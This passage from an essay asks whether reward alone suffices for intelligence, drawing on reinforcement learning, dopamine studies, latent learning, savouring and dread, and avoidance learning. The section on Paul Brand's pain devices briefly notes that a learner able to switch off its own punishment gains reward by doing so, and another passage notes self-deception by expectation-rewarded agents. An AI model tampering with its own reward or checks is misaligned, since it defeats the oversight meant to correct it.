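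In their main example, a honey badger has to bring honey and flowers to a friend beyond a mountain pass. The pass is locked, and a sleeping bear guards the key. The smell of honey or flowers would wake the bear, so the badger has to get the key before collecting either. It also has to drink at a lake on the way or die of thirst. The planner solves small parts of the journey separately and records when and where each is likely to end, in success or in failure. It can then join the parts, check how thirsty the badger will be at each stage, and discard any plan in which it would die. In one simulation where the badger sometimes stumbled off course, the plan had a 30 per cent chance of success.

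Ringstrom and Schrater argue that a reward function would hide this information. If the friend's house is worth 10 and death is worth −10, a journey with an even chance of each has a value of 0, the same as staying at home. The value alone doesn't show whether the badger is safe or in mortal danger. Keeping separate records of success and failure preserves that information, and the badger can reuse the records when it gets a different task.

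That is a good argument for keeping more than a value estimate, but it doesn't remove reward from the problem. The equation for κ has the same form as the one Bowling and colleagues derived for reward, with gc as the reward and (1 − g)c as the discount factor. A badger that maximises its chance of success is maximising expected reward, where finishing the task earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Only the preference for quicker plans adds a second criterion.

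### Can every objective become a reward?

A defender of reward can make a similar reply to each of these proposals, drawing much of it from the researchers' own work. Friston and colleagues equate value with negative free energy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call the gain at each step an intrinsic reward, and they prove that under certain conditions an active inference agent behaves just like an agent rewarded for staying alive.

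| Approach | Reward it could be said to maximise | How that reward differs from an ordinary one |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference | Preferred sensations plus information gained | It depends on what the agent already believes |
| Maximum occupancy | The rarity of its own actions and their results | It depends on the agent's own habits |
| Novelty search | Distance from earlier behaviour | It changes as new behaviour appears |
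| Ringstrom and Schrater's planner | 1 for success, 0 otherwise | Hardly at all |

The reward that Silver and colleagues have in mind comes from the environment, whereas in maximum occupancy the agent's own policy helps determine the reward. An agent that turns left nine times out of ten gains 0.11 for each left turn and 2.30 for each right turn. If it instead turns right nine times out of ten, the two figures swap. Fixed rewards for left and right turns would stay the same. This difference affects behaviour. With a fixed reward and full knowledge of its state, an agent always has a best policy that involves no random choices, whereas the best policy for maximum occupancy stays random even when there is nothing left to learn.

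Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point to animals that keep varying their behaviour long after mastering it. Adult male songbirds, for instance, vary their songs more when they sing alone than when they court a female. This fits their theory, but a reward theorist can explain the variation as practice that helps the male when he later courts a female.

If reward means any quantity that a system's behaviour maximises, then every agent maximises reward, and so does a falling stone. Under that definition, the claim that intelligence requires reward maximisation would hold for any possible mind, so we would learn nothing about minds from it. Silver and colleagues don't rely on rewards made to fit a behaviour, so one can't defend their claim by adopting this definition.

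The claim that reward is necessary is substantive if reward means a signal that the agent learns or plans from, and that is fixed independently of its beliefs and habits. Under this definition, the occupancy agents show that goal-directed behaviour doesn't require reward, at least in small worlds. Nobody has shown the same for human-level intelligence with any of the methods in this section. A defender might prefer a definition between these two, which counts novelty and curiosity as rewards but not everything else. That definition is reasonable and matches how many researchers use the word, but the defender has to say in advance which signals count.

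Silver and colleagues' objections to prediction and to surprise minimisation only partly succeed here. An active inference agent does more than forecast, because it also chooses actions that bring about what it prefers to sense. It isn't confined to one goal either, since Friston and colleagues can give it a different goal by changing its expectations, though choosing the expectations then does the same job as choosing a reward. The objection about goals is stronger against maximum occupancy. An agent designed to keep its options open has a reason to find food, but no particular reason to checkmate an opponent or finish a proof.

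### People who know what to do but don't start

Some people with damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, lose almost all initiative. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane described the condition, now called auto-activation deficit, in the 1980s. Patients may sit for hours doing nothing and report that their minds are empty. Yet they can often respond well when someone asks them a question or gives them a task, and many score normally on intelligence tests.

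In *Disconnecting force from money*, Schmidt and colleagues (2008) tested whether these patients had lost the link between reward and action. They compared 13 patients with 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication for it. In one task, the researchers told participants how hard to squeeze a handgrip. In another, the sum of money on offer varied, and participants won more of it by squeezing harder.

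The patients with auto-activation deficit followed the instructions as well as the people with Parkinson's disease did. Their skin also responded similarly to the sums of money, which suggests that they registered what was at stake. But unlike the people with Parkinson's disease, they didn't squeeze harder for larger sums. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the damage had disconnected the patients' actions from their evaluation of possible rewards.

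Obeying a researcher may also be rewarding, but that doesn't explain why an instruction worked when money didn't. The results fit better with two routes to action, one through expected reward and another through what someone else asks for. The second route was enough for the patients to use abilities they already had. But they had grown up with healthy brains, so the results don't show that they could have acquired those abilities without reward.

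### Mice without dopamine

Experiments on mice that lack dopamine from birth come closer to testing how abilities develop. In 1995 Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter reported engineering mice that could not make this brain chemical. The mice seemed normal at first, but within a few weeks they barely moved and stopped eating. Without treatment they starved. Injections of L-dopa, which the body turns into dopamine, made them active and hungry again for several hours.

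Palmiter's group then tested what the mice could do between injections. In *Distinguishing whether dopamine regulates liking, wanting, and/or learning about rewards* (Robinson et al., 2005), the group trained the mice to find food in a T-shaped maze and gave some of them caffeine, which got them moving without restoring their dopamine. The group concluded that mice can like rewards and learn about them without dopamine, but need dopamine to seek them.

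These mice lacked dopamine but still liked food, so we cannot infer that they learned without reward. Their learning is hard to explain if dopamine carries the brain's only reward prediction error, but the brain may have other ways to learn what is good. The mice had also received L-dopa to keep them alive, so they had not grown up entirely without dopamine.

Friston and colleagues suggest instead that dopamine may set how much confidence the brain places in its expectations, which they call precision. When they reduced this confidence in the mountain-car simulation, the driver first rocked back and forth more than necessary, then dithered at the bottom of the valley, and finally stopped trying. It had already learned the route to the parking place, but its expectations were too weak to make it act. They compare this with the reduced movement seen in Parkinson's disease. Both theories predict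 that a dopamine-deficient mouse could know where food is and fail to go there.

The patients and the mice are better evidence that reward is needed to use intelligence than that it is needed to have it. Rats that explore a maze with no food in it, then take the short route once food appears, suggest the same separation. Engineers have begun to call for this separation in learning systems. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) lists, among the abilities a lifelong learner should have, acquiring knowledge and skills "without relying on the task reward that later makes them useful".

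Even using intelligence may not always depend on one's own reward, since the patients with auto-activation deficit could work on a problem when someone else set it. But they couldn't set themselves one, so whether they had human-level intelligence depends on whether intelligence includes choosing what to think about. Testing whether reward is needed to acquire intelligence would mean following an animal that had never had any reward signal, and without constant care that animal would die before it had learned much.

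## Anticipation: prediction, planning, and looking forward with pleasure or dread

People use "anticipation" to mean three things. Someone with a holiday next month expects to enjoy it, which is a prediction of reward. She can also work out that the road to the airport will be busy and plan to leave early, which takes a model of the world. And she may enjoy thinking about the beach while still at her desk, which is a pleasure in itself. A critic who says that a mind needs anticipation as well as reward could mean any of these. For each, we need to ask whether reward alone would produce it, whether it needs its own training signal, and whether it changes what the agent maximises.

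### Expecting reward

Some of the best evidence that brains predict reward comes from recordings of single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared these recordings with temporal-difference learning. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice.

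When the trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped well below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due. More than a second had passed since the light, with nothing to mark the time, so the monkey's brain must have been tracking when the juice should come. When the experimenters delivered the juice half a second early or late, the neurons responded to it again.

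Temporal-difference learning produces the same pattern of errors. Schultz and colleagues simulated a learner that received two cues and then a reward, and the error moved to the earlier cue. They predicted that if a trained monkey saw the first cue but not the second, its dopamine neurons would fire less when the second was due, even though that cue only signalled juice.

Prediction errors also explain why animals fail to learn some things. If a rat has learned that a light means food, and an experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat doesn't come to expect food from the sound, an effect psychologists call blocking. The rat already expects food when it sees the light, so there is no error to learn from.

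Researchers still dispute exactly what dopamine encodes. But expecting reward is part of learning values in this way, so it needs no further training signal and doesn't change what the agent maximises. The agent does need some way to track how much time has passed since a cue. Schultz and colleagues gave their simulated learner a separate marker for each moment after the cue, and acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how brains represent these intervals.

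Expectations can also affect behaviour in ways that stored values don't explain. *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques* (Ormrod, 2008) describes an experiment by Elliott in which rats ran a maze for either bran mash, a favourite food, or sunflower seeds. The rats that got bran ran faster. On the tenth day Elliott switched them to seeds, and they slowed until they were slower than the rats that had always had seeds. Suppose bran is worth 10 and seeds 4. A learner that corrects half its error each time lowers its estimate from 10 to 7, then to 5.5 and 4.75, but never below 4, the value the other rats would have learned. Perhaps the negative errors slowed the rats directly as well as lowering their expectations. This would fit the proposal by Schultz and colleagues that dopamine both trains predictions and influences the choice of actions.

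### Foreseeing events

A rat can expect food at the end of a corridor without knowing how the corridor relates to the rest of the maze. In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists thought that rats learned mazes without any such knowledge. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes their favourite analogy, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming sensations to outgoing movements. The psychologist Edward Tolman thought that rats learned the layout of the maze instead.

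In 1930 Tolman and Honzik let three groups of hungry rats run a maze. One group found food every day, one never did, and one found food only from the eleventh day on. University of Central Florida's *Psych in Real Life* gives approximate error counts. By the seventh run, both groups without food were making about 20 wrong turns a run, and the fed group was improving faster. On the twelfth run, after finding food just once, the late-fed rats made about as few errors as the rats fed from the start. The rats that never found food still made more than 15 wrong turns a run. Ormrod adds that the late-fed rats went on to do better than the rats fed from the start.

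The late-fed rats can't have learned the whole route from one meal, so they must have learned much of it when there was no food. Tolman called this latent learning and concluded that reward affects whether an animal shows what it knows, not whether it learns. Many textbooks agree, but Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 of them and counted as an error the claim that these experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement.

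The unfed rats did improve somewhat, so something other than food may have rewarded them. They may have enjoyed exploring, although that would also have given them a reason to enter the dead ends. Or they may have felt relief at leaving the maze, which would have taught them the way out. If so, the relief must have been too weak to make them use the route consistently until there was food at the end.

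An experiment that Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish published in 1946 is better evidence of a map. After rats had learned a path to food, the researchers blocked it and offered them 18 other alleys. A rat that had learned only a response to the old path should have chosen an alley right beside it, but few did. By far the most common choice was an alley that offered a short cut to where the food had been. Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that psychologists distort Tolman's 1948 article on these "cognitive maps" when they read it in light of later theories, but the rats' choice is hard to explain unless they had some knowledge of where things were.

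In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) measured how much people rely on such knowledge. Seventeen people each played about 200 rounds of a game for money. In each round they first chose between two symbols. One symbol led to a pink screen seven times in ten and to a blue screen otherwise, and the other symbol did the reverse. Each screen then offered two further options, whose chances of paying out drifted slowly between 25 and 75 per cent.

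Suppose the left symbol usually leads to pink and the right one to blue. A player chooses left, happens to land on blue, and wins. A player who relies on habit should choose left again, because choosing left led to a win. A player who plans should switch to the right symbol, which is the more reliable way back to blue. If the win raises her estimated chance of winning on blue from 40 to 60 per cent, and her estimate for pink stays at 40, her chances are

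left: 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 46 per cent

right: 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 54 per cent

Both habit and planning influenced the players' choices. They tended to repeat a choice that had led to a win, but less so if they had reached the win by the less likely route. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weights were 61 per cent on habit and 39 per cent on planning.

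Daw and colleagues also scanned the players' brains. Prediction errors in the ventral striatum, an area closely associated with dopamine, reflected both habit and planning, although the researchers had expected them to reflect habit alone. The signal reflected planning more in people who planned more. The scans can't show whether dopamine carried the planning part of the signal. The researchers suggest that planning may help to train habits, so that a person can work out a good choice once and later repeat it without thinking.

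A person can choose like a planner without picturing the future. But when people played a similar game in which the paths led through recognisable kinds of object, brain scans taken as they made planned choices showed activity associated with the objects ahead. This suggests that they were picturing what was coming.

In the two-screen game, a map of which symbol led where was useful only for winning money. The game shows less about how people acquire a map, because Daw and colleagues had told the players that each symbol favoured one screen, though not which one. Tolman's rats had to learn their map from scratch. A rat that gets no food learns nothing about food from its turns, but it can still learn from wrongly predicting what lies round each corner. Gläscher, Daw and colleagues (2010), in *States versus Rewards*, found separate brain signals for errors about reward and errors about which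 state follows which.

Foresight therefore doesn't change what an agent maximises, but it probably needs its own training signal. Reward gives an agent a reason to have a map, but doesn't explain how the agent learns the map before needing it. Silver and colleagues, who allow for inborn structure, can reply that natural selection built animals to learn layouts because the knowledge so often led to food later. The latent learning experiments are harder to explain for anyone who thinks that food and similar rewards within a single lifetime are enough to train the whole brain.

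### The pleasure and pain of waiting

An agent could predict rewards and plan routes without feeling anything while it waited. Sutton suggests that a rise in expected reward feels good. This explains the pleasure of hearing good news, but not why someone can enjoy looking forward to a holiday for a whole month, because the prediction error occurs only when the news arrives.

In *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, Loewenstein (1987) included this pleasure, which he called savouring, and its opposite, dread, in a model of how people choose between the present and the future. In a survey, he asked 30 undergraduates for the most they would pay now for a kiss from a film star of their choice, either immediately or after delays of up to ten years. He asked similar questions about gaining 4 dollars and about avoiding a loss of 4 dollars, a loss of 1,000 dollars and a 110-volt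 electric shock.

Under the usual theory of discounting, a given delay should change what the students would pay by the same proportion for all five outcomes. *Behavioral Economics* (Bushong, 2025), a set of lecture slides, explains that what someone will pay for a delayed outcome should equal its immediate worth multiplied by a discount that depends only on the delay. Dividing that amount by what the person would pay for the same outcome now therefore leaves only the discount. But the students would pay more for a kiss in three days than for an immediate one, and more to avoid a distant shock than an immediate one.

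A simplified version of Loewenstein's model shows how this can happen. Suppose a treat is worth 10 when it comes, and a day's delay takes a tenth off the worth of any pleasure. The person also gets 3 from savouring on the day before the treat, 2.1 on the day before that, and so on, with savouring 30 per cent weaker for each day further from the treat. The worth today of a treat T days away is

W(T) = γ^T × u + the sum, for t from 0 to T − 1, of γ^t × a × φ^(T − 1 − t) × u

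Here u is the value of the treat itself (10), γ is the discount factor (0.9), a is the strength of savouring on the last day (0.3), and φ sets how quickly savouring weakens with distance (0.7).

| Delay | Treat itself | Savouring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 day | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 days | 8.1 | 4.8 | 12.9 |
| 3 days | 7.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 |
| 4 days | 6.6 | 6.2 | 12.8 |
| 10 days | 3.5 | 4.8 | 8.3 |

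This person does best to schedule the treat for three days from now, whereas someone who counted only the treat would have it at once. For a shock, the signs are reversed. The total disutility is 10 if the shock comes now and 13.1 if it comes in three days, so the person should get it over with, although discounting alone would recommend putting it off. If dread didn't weaken with distance (φ = 1), a shock ten years away would have a disutility of about 30, three times that of a shock today.

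In 2006 the neuroscientist Gregory Berns and colleagues tested dread with real electric shocks. Some participants dreaded the wait so much that they chose a stronger shock sooner over a weaker one later. Ordinary discounting can't explain this choice, because it treats a shock as worse both for being stronger and for coming sooner. The model can, because the stronger shock now has an unpleasantness of 12, while the weaker one later has 13.1 once dread is included. When participants waited for shocks in a brain scanner with nothing to decide, activity in some areas that respond to pain built up at a different rate in the people who had made such choices than in the others. Berns and colleagues concluded that dread comes partly from attention to the expected pain, not just from fear.

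Savouring and dread may not be the exact opposites that the example assumes. *Impatience and Savoring vs. Dread* (Hardisty and Weber, 2020) attributes differences in how consumers time good and bad experiences to an asymmetry in anticipation. Waiting for something good can involve impatience as well as savouring, so it isn't purely pleasant.

### Is savouring just more reward?

A defender of reward can add the pleasure of waiting to the reward. *Temporal Profiles of Instant Utility During Anticipation, Event, and Recall* (Baucells and Bellezza, 2016) does much the same with utility, adding up what a person gets at each moment from looking forward to an event, from the event itself and from remembering it. Because the total is still a single number, savouring and dread are compatible with maximising one quantity, but they do show that people aren't maximising only the rewards that events bring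 when they happen.

But this new part of the reward depends on what the person believes. Suppose two friends go to the same party, and one has known about it all week while the other found out an hour before. The party is equally good for both, but only the first has had a week of savouring. Silver and colleagues treat an animal's body as part of its environment, and a defender of their view could treat the brain circuits behind savouring the same way. But those circuits would have to draw on a forecast, and forecasting is one of the abilities the reward was supposed to explain.

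It also depends on what the person will do later. In the table, the best choice is to have the treat in three days. When the three days are up, the person faces the same choice, and waiting another three days again looks better than having the treat now. People sometimes save a good bottle of wine this way until it is undrinkable. A person who notices the pattern can no longer honestly look forward to the treat, because she knows she will put it off. An ordinary reward for an action doesn't disappear when the agent correctly predicts its own next choice.

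An agent that gets reward from its expectations could also increase that reward by deceiving itself. If it believes for three days that the treat is coming, it gets a reward of 5.8 even if the treat never comes. So, like Byrnes's camper, an agent that savours needs a separate signal that trains its beliefs for accuracy.

Savouring may also explain why people want news that they can't use. In 2020 Kiyohito Iigaya and colleagues published a study in which people chose whether to find out in advance if something pleasant was coming. Knowing didn't change what they would get, so an agent that counted only outcomes would have had no reason to prefer it. Adding simple savouring wouldn't give the agent a reason either. Suppose there is an even chance of the treat in three days. Someone who finds out now gets 5.8 from savouring if the treat is coming and nothing if it isn't, an average of 2.9. Someone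 who doesn't find out can savour the treat at half strength for all three days, which also comes to 2.9.

Iigaya and colleagues' model adds that the surprise of good news, a prediction error, strengthens the savouring that follows, so finding out is worth more on average than waiting in ignorance. Their brain scans fitted this account. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low down at the front of the brain, followed the value of anticipation. The midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons responded to news that increased this value, and the hippocampus, which is important for memory and imagination, linked the two regions. If they are right, the pleasure of waiting depends on both predicting reward and imagining what is to come, but isn't the same as either.

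It is less clear how savouring affects the experience of the event itself. In *When waiting makes sense*, Vichiengior, Ackermann and Palmer (2025) study how looking forward to a purchase affects what consumers think of it afterwards, and note that researchers know little about the mental processes involved. High hopes could make a good hotel seem better or make it disappointing, as the seeds were to rats that expected bran.

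A mind without savouring or dread could still book a holiday or a dental appointment, so none of this shows that it would be less intelligent. We need these feelings to explain behaviour, specifically when people choose to have their pleasures and pains. But savouring might help an agent that discounts the future too steeply. In the example, a treat a week away is worth only 4.8 by itself, so the person would give it up for anything worth more today. With savouring it is worth 10.7, which gives her a reason to wait. Loewenstein saw implications for how people save and for policies against short-sightedness. Natural selection may have favoured savouring because it makes up for a weakness in the learner, which is also why Singh and colleagues' simulated bird did better with a reward for novelty. A similar simulation could test this by giving short-sighted agents a reward for looking forward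 to things and measuring whether they end up with more food.

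## Avoiding punishment: negative reward or a separate system

In reinforcement learning, a punishment is just a negative reward, although critics also list avoiding punishment among the things a mind needs besides reward. *Frustration due to reward prediction error* describes an agent on a grid with a reward at the right-hand edge and punishments along the upper and lower edges. The agent's moves sometimes go astray, so squares near the punishments get low values. It learns to keep clear of them on its way to the reward, using a single reward signal and no separate system for danger.

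### Where the zero point matters

In a task that never ends, it makes no difference to the best policy whether rewards are positive or negative. Suppose a designer adds a constant c to every reward. The return becomes

G′(t) = G(t) + c + γc + γ²c + … = G(t) + c/(1 − γ)

In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to every reward raises every return equally, so the best policy stays the best. If the possible rewards are 1, 0 and −5, the designer can add 5 to each and make them 6, 5 and 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, every return rises by 50. The agent should avoid the 0 just as carefully as it avoided the −5, although none of its rewards is now negative. The rewards in such a task make some outcomes worse than others, but they don't make any outcome a punishment in its own right.

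This changes if the agent's actions can end the task. Suppose a robot is three steps from the exit of a maze and gets the same reward for every step until it leaves.

| Reward per step | Return from leaving at once | Return from wandering for ever | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2.71 | −10 | Leave |
| +1 (the designer has added 2) | 2.71 | 10 | Wander |

Leaving has the same effect as getting a reward of 0 for ever, and the designer hasn't added 2 to those zeros. If the designer adds 2 to them as well, leaving is worth 17.29. That is 7.29 more than wandering, the same advantage as before the change.

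An animal's rewards stop when it dies, so it matters whether they are positive or negative. An animal whose rewards were nearly all negative would maximise its total reward by dying soon, and natural selection would not have favoured it.

The zero point can also affect learning, even in an endless task. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives 2, and an agent that starts with estimates of 0 always takes the action with the higher estimate. If it happens to try the first action, it gets 1 and never tries the other. Subtracting 3 from both rewards doesn't change the best policy, but the first action now gives −2. This punishment makes the agent explore, because the untried action's estimate of 0 is now higher. It tries that action, gets −1 and stays with it.

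### Why the dogs kept jumping

Solomon (1964) distinguished two ways to train a rat with electric shocks. In escape training, the shock starts when the gate opens and continues until the rat reaches the far end of an alley. In avoidance training, the rat has five seconds to get there before the shock begins, and it usually learns to run fast enough to avoid the shock.

It is easy to explain why a rat runs to escape a shock, because running stops the pain. Avoidance is harder to explain, because a rat that runs in time gets neither a shock nor food. *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?* explains that, under standard theories of reinforcement, the rat should soon stop running.

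In an experiment published in 1953, Solomon and his colleagues put dogs in a box with a barrier across the middle. A light went out, and ten seconds later the floor gave the dogs a severe shock unless they had jumped to the other side. After the dogs had learned to jump in time, the researchers turned the shock off for good. The dogs kept jumping for 200 trials or more, and many jumped faster over time.

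Early psychologists treated avoidance as a reflex. *Avoidance learning* describes Vladimir Bekhterev's dogs, which learned to bend a leg at a signal that came before a shock, much as Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate before food. But in avoidance experiments the animal's response cancels the shock, whereas a dog's salivation doesn't affect whether food arrives.

In 1947 the psychologist O. H. Mowrer proposed that avoidance involves two kinds of learning. The animal first learns to fear the warning signal, because shock follows it. It then learns to do whatever ends the signal, because relief from fear is rewarding. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, critics pointed out that animals can learn to avoid shocks without any warning signal, and that strong avoidance doesn't always come with visible fear. Defenders replied that the passage of time can serve as a warning,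 and that fear is an internal expectation that need not be visible. But once the shocks stop, the animal should gradually lose its fear, and then there would be no relief to reward the avoidance.

Lloyd and Dayan (2016), in *Safety out of control*, connect Mowrer's theory with a form of reinforcement learning called the actor-critic method. One part of the agent, the critic, learns the value of each state, and another, the actor, learns which actions to take. Both learn from the same prediction error. Suppose a shock is worth −10, the other side of the box is worth 0, and the critic corrects half its error each time. By the time the dog first jumps, it has had enough shocks to value the warning at −10.

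| Jump | Value of the warning beforehand | Prediction error after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | −10 | +10 |
| 2nd | −5 | +5 |
| 3rd | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| 10th | −0.02 | +0.02 |

The dog gets no external reward, but 0 is much better than the −10 it expected, so the actor becomes more inclined to jump. By the tenth jump the dog has almost no fear left, but it has never had a negative prediction error after jumping, so nothing has weakened the habit. It could discover that the shocks had stopped only by staying where it was, which it no longer does. Negative reward and prediction errors are therefore enough to explain both the jumping and its persistence.

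Recordings of dopamine in rats fit this account. Lloyd and Dayan describe an experiment by Oleson and colleagues in which a warning of an inescapable shock lowered dopamine in part of the ventral striatum. When rats could avoid the shock, dopamine rose on successful trials and fell on failed ones. *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* proposes that the warning at first lowers dopamine and makes the animal freeze, which prevents it from learning to avoid the shock. With practice, the warning becomes the earliest sign of safety and starts to raise dopamine.

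The human brain also seems to treat avoiding a bad outcome as a kind of reward. *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?* reports brain scans of 16 people who were trying to win money or avoid losing it. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area that responds to rewards, rose both when they won and when they avoided a loss.

Stored habits don't explain all avoidance. Lloyd and Dayan report that when experimenters paired a shock with morphine, rats later worked less to avoid that shock. The rats must have had some idea of what they were avoiding. Animals also seem to learn how much control they have. Dogs that had received inescapable shocks were later slow to escape from shocks they could escape. A reward maximiser would also behave this way if it had learned from experience that its actions made no difference.

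### When avoiding a loss counts as a gain

*Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues, 2015) studied a similar effect with money. People repeatedly chose one symbol from a pair. In some pairs, one symbol won money 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. In other pairs, one lost money 25 per cent of the time and the other 75 per cent.

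The participants learned about equally well from gains and losses, although a simple learner should do better with gains. When it finds the better of two winning symbols, it keeps choosing it, and its estimate of that symbol's value rises well above its estimate for the other. With losses, it abandons the worse symbol as soon as it looks slightly worse, so the two estimates stay close together and the learner makes more mistakes.

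Palminteri and colleagues explain this by supposing that people judge each outcome against the average for its context. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the average of the two symbols is 0.5 in the winning pairs and −0.5 in the losing pairs. Relative to these averages, an outcome of zero counts as a loss of 0.5 in the winning pairs and a gain of 0.5 in the losing pairs.

| Symbol | True average | Average relative to context |
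|---|---|---|
| Wins 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Wins 25% of the time | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Loses 25% of the time | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Loses 75% of the time | −0.75 | −0.25 |

The two problems are now identical, so a learner should find them equally easy. Subtracting a constant does no harm within either context, but the constant differs between contexts, which distorts comparisons between them. The learner would wrongly prefer a symbol that loses a quarter of the time to one that wins a quarter of the time. When Palminteri and colleagues later asked people to choose between symbols from different pairs, people's choices showed this distortion, most strongly if they had also seen the rejected symbol's outcome during learning.

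With that extra information, the brain's response to bad outcomes also shifted from the anterior insula, an area associated with pain and disgust, to the ventral striatum. Palminteri and colleagues suggest that judging outcomes by their context reduces the need for a separate punishment system. This way of judging may take years to develop. In *The Computational Development of Reinforcement Learning during Adolescence*, teenagers learned better from reward than from punishment, and a simple learning model that ignores context fit their choices better than one that includes it.

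### Parkinson's disease and the two pathways

Some evidence suggests that the brain learns from good and bad outcomes through partly separate circuits. In the dorsal striatum, one group of neurons promotes actions and another suppresses them. Dopamine excites the first group and inhibits the second, so a burst of dopamine should teach an animal to repeat what it just did, and a dip should teach it not to.

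Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and the usual medication raises dopamine levels. In 2004 Michael Frank, Lauren Seeberger and Randall O'Reilly used this difference in dopamine to test the theory. Patients learned to choose between symbols in three pairs. In the easiest pair, symbol A was correct 80 per cent of the time and symbol B 20 per cent. A patient could master this pair by learning that A was good or that B was bad. To find out which, the researchers then paired A and B with other symbols.

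Patients off medication were better at avoiding B than at choosing A, and patients on medication were better at choosing A. Frank and colleagues explained that patients off medication had too little dopamine, so their dopamine bursts after good outcomes were weak, but they could still learn from the dips after bad ones. Medication strengthened the effect of good outcomes but kept dopamine too high for the dips to have an effect.

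*Separating the effect of reward from corrective feedback* (2017) argues that such experiments don't separate the effect of reward from the effect of practice. Participants in Frank's task only saw whether they had been correct, and didn't win or lose anything. In 2012 Tamara Shiner and colleagues gave patients medication at different stages of a similar task. The medication made no difference during learning, but it did when the patients later had to choose, so it may have changed how they used what they knew.

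Even if Frank and colleagues are right, both pathways respond to the same dopamine signal. The brain would then have separate circuits for learning to act and learning to refrain, but not necessarily separate measures of reward and punishment. Lloyd and Dayan describe how the circuits also differ in how long their effects last. When researchers stimulated the action-promoting neurons each time a mouse touched a particular sensor, the mouse came to prefer that sensor and still preferred it after the stimulation stopped. Stimulating the action-suppressing neurons made the mouse avoid the sensor, but the avoidance soon disappeared.

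Circuits for reward and punishment also affect each other. *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors* reports that when rewards and punishments occur in the same setting, people learn more from rewards, and the striatum responds more strongly to errors in predicting them. By contrast, *Competing value signals impair reward-learning via dopaminergic mechanisms and increase exploration* found that people had more difficulty learning about reward when a symbol could bring money in one pairing and pain or a financial loss in another. A threat may make people pay more attention to rewards in general but confuse them about a symbol that can bring both reward and punishment.

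### Acting for rewards, holding still for threats

A general reward maximiser should be able to learn to act or to hold still, whichever brings more reward. People find some combinations of response and outcome much easier to learn than others. In *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment* (Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues, 2012), people learned by trial and error whether to respond to each of four pictures.

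| | Correct response: act | Correct response: hold still |
|---|---|---|
| To win a reward | Easier | Harder |
| To avoid a punishment | Harder | Easier |

*Causal role of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex* describes a version with electric shocks as the punishment. Each picture appeared 45 times, and the correct response led to the better outcome 70 per cent of the time, so the four problems were equally hard in principle. People seem to have an innate tendency to approach what promises a reward and to hold back from what threatens harm. In this experiment, a weak electric current over the right prefrontal cortex reduced the tendency to hold back but not the tendency to approach, which suggests that they are partly separate.

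Such a bias could affect learning as well as action. *Prefrontal signals precede striatal signals* tested this with 36 people, who had to press a left button, press a right button or do nothing. They readily learned that pressing a button had led to a reward, but were slow to learn that doing nothing had led to a punishment.

Innate reactions can be stronger than learning. Lloyd and Dayan describe squirrel monkeys that pulled at their leashes when shocked, although pulling made the next shock come sooner. The monkeys apparently couldn't stop themselves. The psychologist Robert Bolles argued in 1970 that animals quickly learn to avoid a danger only if the required response resembles one of their natural defences, such as fleeing or freezing. On his view, laboratory rats quickly learn to run from a shock because they are already inclined to run.

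These reactions are hard to explain as reward maximisation within a lifetime, because they make the monkeys and the human participants worse off. Natural selection explains them more easily. An animal that meets a predator can rarely try several responses and compare the results, so a defence that is usually right may be better than one it would have to learn.

### Growing up without pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain, although they can feel touch, warmth and pressure. In 2006 James Cox and colleagues described six such children from three families in northern Pakistan. All six had bitten and injured their lips or tongues in early childhood, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had had broken bones or bone infections, which adults noticed only because the child was limping or not using a limb. The researchers had first heard of a boy who performed in the street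 by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died before he was 14, after jumping off a roof.

The children's parents and teachers considered them normally intelligent. The older ones had learned which events ought to hurt, and they acted as if in pain after a football tackle. So a child can learn language and understand other people without feeling pain, at least if adults protect them. Children without pain still have other negative experiences, such as hunger, scolding and loneliness, so we can't infer from them what a mind would be like without any punishment. But these experiences, even combined with knowledge of what is dangerous, are not enough to keep a child safe from injury.

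The surgeon Paul Brand tried to build an artificial substitute for pain. His leprosy patients had lost feeling in their hands and feet and often injured them badly. He and his colleagues made gloves and socks with pressure sensors that set off a warning sound, but patients ignored it when they wanted to finish a task. The team then replaced the sound with an electric shock to a part of the body that still had feeling. Patients switched the device off before doing anything that might trigger it. A learner that can turn off its own punishment gets more reward by doing so, which supports Byrnes's argument that the learner must not control the circuits that calculate its reward.

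### Two learners in one robot

Engineers have tested whether a separate system for punishment is useful. In 2017 Stefan Elfwing and Ben Seymour introduced MaxPain, an algorithm with separate learners for reward and punishment. The reward learner estimates the best that could follow from each action, and the punishment learner estimates the worst.

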